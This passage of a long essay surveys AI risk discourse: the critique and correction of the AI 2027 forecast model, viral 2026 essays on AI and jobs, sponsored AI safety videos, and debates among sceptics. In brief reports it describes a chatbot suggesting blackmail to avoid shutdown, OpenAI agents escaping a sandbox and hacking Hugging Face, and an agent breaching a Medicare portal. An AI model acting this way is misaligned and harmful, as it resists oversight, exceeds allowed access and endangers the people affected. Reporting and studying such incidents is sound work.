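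The model's assumption about how much AI speeds up research did not fit the past. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that software progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI tools was between 3% and 30%.

The most embarrassing problem was a graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared online as AI 2027's prediction. Its curve did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it did not represent the simulation after comparing it with real runs. In the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph also left out the two oldest AI models, which would have made the fit look worse, and the version on the website showed one recent AI model with twice its real score.

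### The team's reply

Lifland replied on LessWrong, partly on Kokotajlo's behalf. He thanked titotal, acknowledged several mistakes, including the graph, and promised the $500 under the team's scheme for rewarding corrections. He disagreed with the main conclusion, writing that even without the faster curve, the updated model gave superhuman coders a better than 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He still considered it the "least bad" model of its kind and wanted to publish it so that others could see the reasoning and improve on it. At first he said the critique would not move the team's median much, but he later added a note that it might.

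A dissatisfied reader on LessWrong wrote that smart people with a good record felt 2027 was plausible and had found functions that matched the feeling. The reader counted this as evidence, but of a different kind from extending an established trend. Lifland agreed with most of this. He admitted that he had hesitated to add a prominent warning about how much the model depended on intuition, because he feared that people outside the rationalist community would then dismiss it as useless, and he suspected himself of motivated reasoning. The supplement has carried such a warning since December 2025.

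His later account on AXRP supports the reader. The team had settled the story's timing before finishing the timelines supplement, which mainly explained their reasoning. An early version of the argument did influence them, though, and was the main reason Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028.

### Who found what

titotal was not the only person checking. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, and the supplement says that someone called Peter Johnson suggested or inspired every change. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the revision as a response to a draft of titotal's critique, but Lifland's own acknowledgement is better evidence. The revision moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 by the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 by the second. The biggest change was a better allowance for diminishing returns, the tendency of each further advance in research to take more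 effort. Lifland also gave the 10% a range of possible values, as titotal thought he should.

In December 2025 the AI 2027 team reported a bug in its formula for how much AI speeds up research. A speed of 1.1 means that research goes 10% faster than it would without AI, so only the 0.1 should grow, but the code applied the growth to the whole 1.1. In the team's example, research halfway to a superhuman coder should have been going 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug had moved Lifland's median about nine months earlier.

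The supplement doesn't identify who found the bug. titotal had probably seen its effects in June, because the correct formula never falls below 1 and fixing the bug largely removes the mismatch with 2022.

The team replaced the whole model that month. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI in the early stages.

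### Would a journal have caught the errors?

The economist and blogger Tyler Cowen called titotal's critique excellent and said that it vindicated a view he had held for years, that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". Zvi Mowshowitz called this absurd. He pointed out that a physicist had examined the work in public, shared the code behind the criticism and let the authors respond, and that they were fixing their mistakes. He considered this peer review and thought it worked better than the version journals use.

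The speed of the responses supports his side of the argument. Johnson's suggestions had changed the model within five weeks of publication, and titotal's critique followed in June. The community also rewarded titotal. When Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about the critique, it had 273 karma (points from other users' votes) on LessWrong, more than Mowshowitz had ever received for a post there. Journal reviewers would probably have missed the nine-month bug, because few of them read code line by line.

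But a reviewer would probably have asked, as titotal did, for an equation for the curve, a reason for the 10%, and a comparison with past data. The supplement contained almost no equations. More than 100 people had commented on AI 2027 before it came out, yet these gaps remained, perhaps because some of them had seen only parts of it. Public checking also depends on volunteers, who might never examine a less popular forecast. titotal looked only at the supplement on dates, and did so because the scenario had gone viral, by which time its readers had already seen the uncorrected version.

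The team could have had both kinds of review by posting the scenario in April and sending the supplement to a journal, as Bostrom did with his paper on existential risks.

### How the forecast has turned out

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story with actual events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the story places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen after 32 months, in December 2027.

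The story predicted that AI would score 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. AI was helping with software research less than the story predicted, so Marcus was right to doubt that it would be great at this by the end of 2025. METR's time horizon was growing almost exactly as fast as in a typical run of the model that matched the story's dates, but at only 66% of the pace shown on the faulty graph. The graph had therefore made the forecast look less accurate than it was.

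The authors graded their own predictions, though they published all of them, with the results, in a spreadsheet. The 65% also depends on how they averaged the results. They chose to group the predictions into categories first, which gave a less flattering figure than the 75% from a simple average. In July they added a note saying that newer data put the pace at about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated it at 70% to 90%.

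Their forecasts moved later and then earlier again. In the table, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Coding counts as fully automated when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
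| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Coding fully automated | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Coding fully automated | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Coding fully automated | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the change in April mainly to faster progress in coding than they had expected. Kokotajlo had been so impressed by one new model that he cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for full automation from three years to one.

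The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the story reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. Everyone on the team now thought an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They called for a pause and an international agreement, which they had proposed in a later scenario, AI 2040.

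The team wrote the update in a hurry and warned that it might contain errors. It also relies heavily on a rough estimate for one company. Still, it returned their forecast to roughly the original date, which they had moved away from during 2025 and back towards during 2026.

Even if the date turns out to be right, the 2025 model reached it partly through a bug and an arbitrary 10%. But its replacement did worse on one important point. To correct a real mistake, the team reduced the early help it expected from AI, which was the main reason the new forecast was slower. METR's estimate suggests that this help arrived sooner than the new model allowed.

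### Who was influenced

AI 2027 drew almost a million visitors in its first few weeks, according to its team, whose members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, recommended the scenario while noting that nobody can know the future.

There is less evidence of how readers acted on it. titotal said that some had based life decisions on it, and considered the model far too weak for that. A defender of the scenario looked for examples and found people saving less or putting off having children. The defender thought these were reasonable precautions, since carrying on as normal is also a bet on how AI will develop. This resembles Boaz Barak's point about stocking up before the pandemic, but delaying a family for several years is a much greater sacrifice than storing dry food.

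The most powerful reader of AI 2027 may have been JD Vance, the American vice president. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of an article in The Guardian, says that Vance seemed to refer to AI 2027 in a May 2025 interview while talking about the AI arms race with China. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), based on the same article, leaves out "seemed". Neither mentions any decision Vance made because of it. In the story, fear of China drives the company towards disaster, but one commenter on titotal's critique worried that real politicians would take the story as a reason to race harder.

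## Viral essays and sponsored videos in 2026

In February 2026, ten months after AI 2027, two essays about AI and work reached tens of millions of screens within days, and journalists partly blamed one of them for a fall in share prices. Both are about economic disruption rather than existential risk, but they are useful here because people recorded how far they spread and, in one case, what happened the next day. Such evidence is rare for writing about extinction. By that February, groups worried about extinction were also paying video makers to reach large audiences.

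### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research sells investment analysis through a Substack newsletter. Its founder, James van Geelen, is a former paramedic with degrees in biology and psychology. Lichtenberg (2026) called him Substack's top finance writer in *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the firm published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", based on an idea it had developed with a friend, Alap Shah. The essay is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction" and hoped it would prepare readers for unlikely but very bad outcomes.

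When the memo opens, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. AI has worked even better than investors hoped. Companies raise profits by replacing office workers with AI agents, and they spend the savings on more AI. Laid-off workers buy less, so firms that sell to consumers lose revenue and cut costs by replacing more staff. Citrini called this a feedback loop "with no natural brake". Measured output keeps growing at first, but the machines producing it don't spend money, and pundits in the story call the result "Ghost GDP". By the second quarter of 2027 the economy is in recession.

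Citrini argues that falling sales can give a company a reason to spend more on AI, whereas in an ordinary recession companies would cut that spending too. Its example is an imaginary company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. The company's AI budget has quadrupled, but its combined spending on staff and AI has fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

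The layoffs also hit the people who spend the most. Citrini put the top 10% of earners at more than half of American consumer spending, and assumed that a 2% fall in white-collar jobs would cut non-essential spending by 3% to 4%. AI agents ruin middlemen such as the delivery company DoorDash and the credit-card networks by comparing prices for their owners and avoiding fees. Software companies default on their loans in 2027. Lenders then begin to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market, because it depends on office workers' salaries.

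### The next day's share falls

On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones index fell 800 points. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the essay "may have played a role". Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this was the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

A commenter on a LessWrong post sharing the essay, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, noted that DoorDash was down 6.6% that day, Mastercard 5.8% and American Express 7.2%, while the S&P 500 was down only 1%. The comparison with the index matters because investors had plenty of other bad news. Krugman pointed out that the Supreme Court had just struck down most of Donald Trump's tariffs, Trump had responded with new ones, the European Union had suspended work on its trade deal with the United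 States, and many people feared an American attack on Iran.

That news could easily account for a 1% fall in the whole market, but it doesn't explain why a food-delivery company and two card companies did five or six percentage points worse than the index. An essay about the ruin of delivery and card companies does explain that. But the commenter had listed only shares that the essay mentioned and that had fallen. Investors were also already nervous about AI. Eleven days earlier, Citrini had written of software companies that "the threat of a threat was enough to reprice them".

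IBM is a weaker example of the essay's influence. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), a reply on Substack, reports that IBM's shares fell about 13% and credits the essay with helping to set off the falls. But on the same day, Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many companies still run on IBM machines. This news from a competitor would probably have hurt IBM even without the essay.

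The essay therefore seems to have caused much of the extra fall in the share prices of the companies it named, an unknown part of the fall in the market as a whole, and perhaps little of IBM's. Even where it moved prices, investors need not have believed it, since someone who thinks a story is nonsense may still sell because they expect others to. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, helped the essay reach investors by sharing it with the comment "And you think I'm bearish." Ruohang Feng, who translated the essay (Citrini and Shah, 2026), wrote that it had reportedly passed 20 million views on X in a day.

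### What the economists objected to

Within days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Flight began with current data showing that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before and that the share of people who used AI at work every day was "unexpectedly stable". These figures count against Citrini's statement that AI layoffs had begun in early 2026. They can't refute the rest of the story, because advertisements for software jobs don't collapse in it until November and December 2026.

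Flight's second argument was that rising computing prices would slow the loop. Replacing office workers on this scale would take vastly more computing power, and the demand would push up its price. Once a task costs more to do with AI than with a person, companies will keep the person. Whether that happens in time depends on how fast the amount of computing needed for each task falls, and Citrini assumed that AI would keep getting cheaper.

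The deeper disagreement is about where the money goes. When AI lowers costs, prices fall and people can afford more, and somebody eventually invests, spends or pays tax on the extra profits. Flight argued that the crisis could happen only if wages collapsed completely and the owners of AI spent nothing. That is a stronger condition than the scenario needs, because demand can fall even if the owners spend some of their gains. Suppose $100 of income moves from workers who would have spent $90 of it to shareholders who spend $50. Total spending falls by $40 unless lower prices, new investment or the government makes up the difference. Flight's expectation that they would had good historical support.

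Krugman was "quite sure" that Citrini was wrong about the wider economy. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing a recession, and the technology boom of the 1990s caused one only when it ended. The one exception he allowed was that the losers from AI, if they were deeply in debt, might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but debt is central to Citrini's story, in which mortgages and loans to software companies lead to a financial crisis. Whether the exception applies depends on how much American debt relies on office salaries that AI could replace, and finding that out would take data on borrowers.

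On LessWrong, a reader asked why the central bank could not create money and give it to households. Another replied that it could, but might not, and that even a 95% chance of the authorities getting it right leaves a 5% chance of disaster. That is a fair defence of a scenario about unlikely outcomes, but it also makes the essay harder to prove wrong, since a healthy economy in 2028 would be what its authors thought most likely.

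Krugman compared the reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened some listeners who took it for news. He thought both audiences were already anxious, so the stories revealed their fear more than they caused it.

### Matt Shumer's 80 million views

Matt Shumer published "Something Big Is Happening" on X about two weeks before Citrini's memo, and Fortune republished it on 11 February. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asked readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. He thought AI had reached the same stage. He wrote that one of the latest models showed something that felt to him "like judgment. Like taste."

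The essay had over 20 million views within 24 hours and 65 million after two days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a newsletter post. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a reported total of more than 80 million. X counts a view when a logged-in user sees a post, so the total can include repeat views and people who never read the essay, which takes about 20 minutes. Nevertheless, SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million*, a company blog post, equated 72 million views with more than a third of X's users, and Pavón, a critic, wrote in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that people had read it over 70 million times.

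Shumer runs OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant called HyperWrite. He told CNBC that his core message was that workers should start using and experimenting with AI. Some of those who took the advice would be potential customers, which doesn't make the advice bad but is something readers should know.

Pavón also wrote that there was "no doubt" Shumer had used AI to write the essay. That would not be surprising, given what his company makes, but prose style alone can't prove it. Using AI also wouldn't settle whether the essay's claims are true. It would matter more to readers who took the essay as a personal confession from someone frightened by what he had seen.

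Most critics agreed with Shumer that AI was improving quickly but objected to how he presented this and what he concluded from it. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, checked the essay claim by claim and found that "almost nothing in the post is a lie", but that Shumer had left out the context and caveats, so it read like a sales pitch. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, called the essay's tone and conclusions irresponsible. Pavón complained that nearly all the evidence was personal, such as Shumer's account of telling an AI what to build, walking away and coming back to finished work. One person's success with programming is weak evidence of how soon an insurer or a hospital will change how it works.

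Pavón also criticized the comparison with COVID-19. Unlike a virus, AI can't spread without getting through company budgets, regulation and questions of legal liability. The comparison is also selective. The alarm of February 2020 proved right, but plenty of people have sounded just as certain about disasters that never came.

The technology writer M.G. Siegler was kinder to Shumer's essay, which had reached people the experts had not. In *Love It If We Made It*, he recommended it as a good overview for people who don't follow AI, mainly because it was easier to digest than a recent essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

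Shumer's essay reportedly had about four times as many views on X as Citrini's, but only Citrini's had a measurable effect. Citrini named companies whose shares readers could sell the next morning. Any effect of Shumer's essay would be harder to measure, because it asked people to change how they worked, which they might do slowly or would have done anyway.

### Paying for an audience

Shumer and Citrini attracted readers on their own. For about a decade, wealthy technology donors who worried about extinction had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade universities, think tanks and governments to take the risk from AI seriously. More recently, some of the groups they support have turned to the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a story from The Washington Post, describes several of these efforts.

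ControlAI, a British non-profit, is the clearest example of how sponsorship can widen an organisation's reach. The videos on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of sponsorship, because those channels had built their audiences over years and most viewers would have watched whatever came out that week. It also leaves out what ControlAI paid. But a small organisation without an audience could not have reached so many people by itself.

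Hank Green, the host who made the SciShow deal, said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His unpaid interviews included critics of the AI companies' hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction by AI. ControlAI had paid for time with viewers who trust him, evidently without buying his opinion, and those viewers might reasonably assume that he found the message more convincing than he did.

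Other groups train new video makers. The Frame Fellowship in San Francisco covers flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production costs, according to its listing, *The Frame Fellowship*. In return, 60% of the work fellows made during the eight-week programme had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. One of the fellowship's founders had turned down a six-figure consulting job after reading AI 2027. Frame reports that its first 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, made over 260 pieces between January and March 2026, with an estimated 7 million views. That averages about 27,000 views per piece, though one or two hits could account for much of the total. *Meet the Fellows* announced a second group, which began a ten-week programme in September.

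In July 2026 nearly 60 creators moved into Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley that the rationalist community uses as a conference centre, for a programme called Plz Don't Kill Us. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, paid part of the cost. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* reports that fellows lived there rent-free but had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. They could choose any subject, and the organisers tried hard to convince them that it need not be AI.

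Most fellows had no hits, and some of the most popular videos had nothing to do with AI. But one fellow's video correcting false claims about how much water data centres use got more than 6 million views. A fashion creator with 1.3 million followers posted about a security breach involving OpenAI. An organiser hoped the programme would end up with more views per dollar than advertising.

Competition for attention also affects what creators make. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being switched off. The video flopped. Spartz then found a more violent detail in the research paper, changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and got 10 million views. The detail was real, but this kind of success gives creators a reason to look for the most frightening line in the next paper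 too.

### Two hours of attention for a dollar

Mox, a workspace in San Francisco, claimed in an advertisement for video makers that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields "approximately 120 viewer minutes". It presented this as a bargain and a reason to start a fellowship. The figure is based on *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, a September 2025 study by Chen and Abramovitch. Chen's organisation, Manifund, funds such videos and was considering a fellowship at Mox, as he disclosed in the study's introduction.

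Marcus Abramovitch did most of the work. For each channel he multiplied the number of views by the length of the videos and by the share of each video that people watch. Some creators sent him their real viewing figures. For the others he assumed that people watch 33%. He then applied three weights and divided by the cost, including a fair wage for unpaid work:

quality-adjusted minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message) ÷ cost

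The audience weight is 1 for a randomly chosen person and higher for someone more influential. Fidelity measures how well a video gets its point across compared with an average one by Robert Miles, one of the first people to make YouTube videos about AI safety. The message weight runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the video matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. Good channels earned 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar by this measure. Mox describes its 120 simply as viewer minutes and gives no calculation in its pitch, so the figures may not be comparable. Abramovitch estimates that ordinary YouTube advertising buys about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

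Creators soon disputed the inputs, many of them in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*. Abramovitch had credited Miles with 31.6 million minutes at a cost of $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar before any weights. Miles answered that his grants came to only about $300,000 and that the study omitted his videos for another channel, Computerphile. Including them raised the total to about 144 million minutes, which would make about 480 minutes per dollar, 15 times as many. Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about cost, since the $1 million included the value of Miles's time and the $300,000 did not. Michael Trazzi, who makes short TikTok clips, recalculated his own score as 389 instead of 18. He also reported that viewers watched only about 12% of his most popular podcasts, so the assumption of 33% could make podcasts look almost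 three times as good as they are.

The ranking also depends on counting minutes watched rather than views. If 100 million people watch a two-minute video to the end, they watch 200 million minutes in total. If 4 million people finish an hour-long video, they watch 240 million, so the long video scores higher even though the short one reached 25 times as many people. When one commenter re-ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first.

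These totals don't show whether anyone changed their mind. A minute counts the same whether the viewer already fears AI, has never thought about it, or finds the argument ridiculous. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to the study, calls viewer minutes the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Abramovitch did have some evidence of action, because three people told him that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Three careers may matter more to the field than a million views that lead to no action, but they don't show how the videos affect the average viewer. Finding that out would take surveys or experiments that compare people who have seen a video with similar people who have not.

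### Who is paying, and does it matter?

Critics of the movement say that rich donors have manufactured the alarm. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto chief, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. When the Berkeley programme opened for applications, the investor Marc Andreessen called the inner circle of AI doomerism a "lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Donald Trump also accuse the campaigners of wanting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Two of the movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic.

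Some of this is true. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. When Transformer's reporter asked people at the Berkeley programme about manufacturing a grassroots movement, most shrugged, and one fellow agreed that it fitted the technical definition. Another argued that artists have always needed backers and that people either respond to the work or don't.

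Yudkowsky and others were arguing about dangerous superintelligence on email lists before there was much money in it, so donors did not invent the fear. The money has not made extinction a leading public worry either. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked extinction last among possible concerns about AI, after job losses and harm to relationships. Seismic has a reason to stress how much persuading remains, but if the finding is right, Sacks can't blame extinction videos for most of the hostility to AI.

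The theory about Anthropic has a similar problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led AI 2027, denied that campaigners were trying to help AI companies. He worried instead that many people in AI safety were "too cozy" with the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them. An investor in Anthropic would also lose money if governments stopped all work on superintelligence, as some of the groups paying for videos want. Anthropic said that all AI companies, itself included, need more scrutiny.

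The better objection is that funding narrows what creators say, even when nobody gives them orders. Ronny Fernandez, who helped run the Berkeley programme, said he would encourage a fellow to argue against taking extinction seriously. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and never saw one that made that argument. The organisers had chosen people they liked, and the fellows then spent a month among experts who mostly shared one view. The prospect of future work may have a similar effect. Frame lists it as a success that 60% of its fellows went on to get funding or contracts from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and similar groups, and a creator who hopes for the same has little reason to make fun of the cause.

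The same test applies to the other side. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. A couple of weeks before he attacked the Berkeley course, the firm had finished its own eight-week course for content creators in San Francisco. Transformer does not report what the firm's fellows posted, so the course is evidence that the firm wants influence over online media but not that it pays people to praise AI. Sacks has started his own AI super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Shumer's own company sells AI, so he had a commercial interest without needing a sponsor.

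The news outlets covering this argument have ties of their own. The Washington Post disclosed in its story that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. Moskovitz's philanthropy is the main funder of Transformer, whose publisher trains and funds journalists to work in other newsrooms.

Disclosure rules only partly deal with this. The US Federal Trade Commission expects paid endorsers of a product to disclose the payment clearly if the audience would not otherwise expect it. But those rules are about selling things, and the commission's powers mostly cover businesses, so it is less clear how they apply when a non-profit pays for a warning about extinction. YouTube requires creators to declare sponsorships, whoever the sponsor is, and labels the video as including paid promotion. Super PACs must report their spending to the Federal Election Commission, but its rules don't specifically require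 creators paid by a super PAC to tell viewers.

All these rules work best for a single sponsored video. A creator who lived rent-free in Berkeley in July and makes unpaid posts about AI in October has no sponsorship to declare, although viewers might still want to know about the free housing.

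## Hopeful, frightening and sceptical writing about AI

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, posted a thread on X that got human extinction onto the national news. Sponsors of AI safety videos had been trying to do this for years. Over the next three months, newsletter writers and other commentators argued about whether the danger was real and whether warnings about it do more harm than good.

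### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. He added that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before the decade ended. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC programme Newsnight that this was "not unreasonable".

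Noahpinion's newsletter post *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists earlier researchers who had left AI companies with similar warnings, including Hinton in 2023 and Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024. It also cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers. The median researcher put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 5% to 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The average was 15% to 20% because a minority gave much higher figures. On 10 September, Doyle (2026) remarked in *Will AI kill us all?* that few people had known what AI researchers thought.

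Noahpinion offers only a guess as to why Coxon reached so many more people than his predecessors. AI had just solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, adds that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. Readers in September could therefore connect recent events with a warning that had once sounded like science fiction.

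The response was quick. Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Coxon, since Amodei's stated reasons were the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI that improves itself without human help.

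Coxon had no institution behind him when he posted, but he owed much of his audience to the two he had left. Prospect complained that journalists had assumed that people who make the technology must know best, and had hardly questioned a junior researcher's claims. That is a fair point about the forecast. An employee is a good witness to what colleagues believe and how a company behaves, but working there doesn't reveal what a future machine would do. Prospect also argued that the real counter-argument concerns framing, because AI's boosters and its doomers (the critics' word for people who expect AI to kill everyone) both advertise its awesome power. This might explain why the story appeals to companies, but it doesn't show whether the story is true.

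### Ordinary dangers and drastic remedies

Some sceptics accepted that AI was dangerous but thought extinction was the wrong thing to worry about. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, treated an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal as a mundane security failure and argued that AI companies' fixation on "a coming machine god" was making such failures worse. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, objected to the eccentric way a few companies were pursuing progress in AI, not to the progress itself.

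Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, was more dismissive. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that people believe in mainly because of films, and rated it alongside an alien landing. Yet he has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist, and he counts biological warfare as a real existential risk. The second view makes his comparison with aliens harder to defend, since AI 2027 ends with an AI using biological weapons. Anyone who thinks such weapons could kill everyone has to explain why a very capable AI could not or would not use them.

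Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, attacked the proposed remedies in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (2026), which begins with a talk Nick Bostrom gave in 2019. Bostrom compared inventing things to taking balls out of an urn. Most are harmless or mixed, but a black ball would make civilisation unsustainable, and nobody could put it back. He suggested that preventing this might require monitoring everybody all the time, though he admitted this had "huge problems and risks". Weiss-Blatt sees the same attitude in a June paper from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, that lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is breaking a ban on advanced AI research. They include polygraphs, sting operations and monitoring what people type into AI systems.

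Someone can list methods without planning to use them all, but Weiss-Blatt has found a real difficulty for anyone who wants a ban. An unenforced ban would give little protection, and enforcing one requires monitoring someone. Writers who frighten readers into supporting a ban ought to say who would do the monitoring.

Other replies were about the writers instead of the danger. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #189* that opponents' main strategy was now to attack anyone connected with AI safety, especially effective altruists. Johnston (2026) argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were promoting many of these attacks. Each side accused the other of serving its funders. Who funds each side is worth knowing, but it can't settle whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

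### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

On 20 September Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker had criticised predictions of AI catastrophe in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and on social media, and Alexander had been arguing about AI in public for years. Neither man is an AI researcher; Pinker is a psychologist at Harvard and Alexander is a psychiatrist.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) turned down the challenge to debate. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He apologised for any offence but stood by his view that most of the doomers' scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied with an open letter. He agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said he had wanted one because he found Pinker's public writing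 on AI dishonourable. He then answered Pinker's arguments in writing, which was more useful to readers than a debate would have been.

They disagreed first about intelligence. Pinker objected to treating it as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He thought that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it needs knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment.

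Alexander replied that he needed only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that at some point they will pass people. He cited research that found a general factor of ability in people, rats and other animals, meaning that individuals or species that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. Another study found that a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores. Current models are still better at some things than others, but Alexander expects that if they keep improving, they will overtake people even in the models' weakest subjects.

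He also cited a joke paper from 2017 that "proved" no machine could ever be larger than a human. Its argument was that some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, so size is not one quantity and it makes no sense to call a machine bigger than a person. Yet a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person, so a word can be vague in close cases and still be clear in extreme ones.

The joke is effective against the claim that "smarter than a human" is meaningless, but less so against Pinker's point about knowledge. A general factor shows that abilities improve together, but it can't show how much a machine could achieve without slow experiments in the physical world. Alexander's most striking example of progress was an OpenAI model that solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician can prove a theorem without a laboratory,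 so a proof is little evidence of how fast AI could develop a drug or a weapon. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* describes a related sceptical argument, that each addition to intelligence may bring a smaller benefit than the last.

The two men's past predictions favour Alexander. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson (2022) recalls an email discussion in which Pinker and Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus had pointed out that early models could not add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and they did. In 2023 Pinker still doubted that AI would improve exponentially. This is a good reason to trust Alexander's judgement of AI's future abilities, but a weaker reason to trust his judgement of its goals.

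### Would a superintelligence want power?

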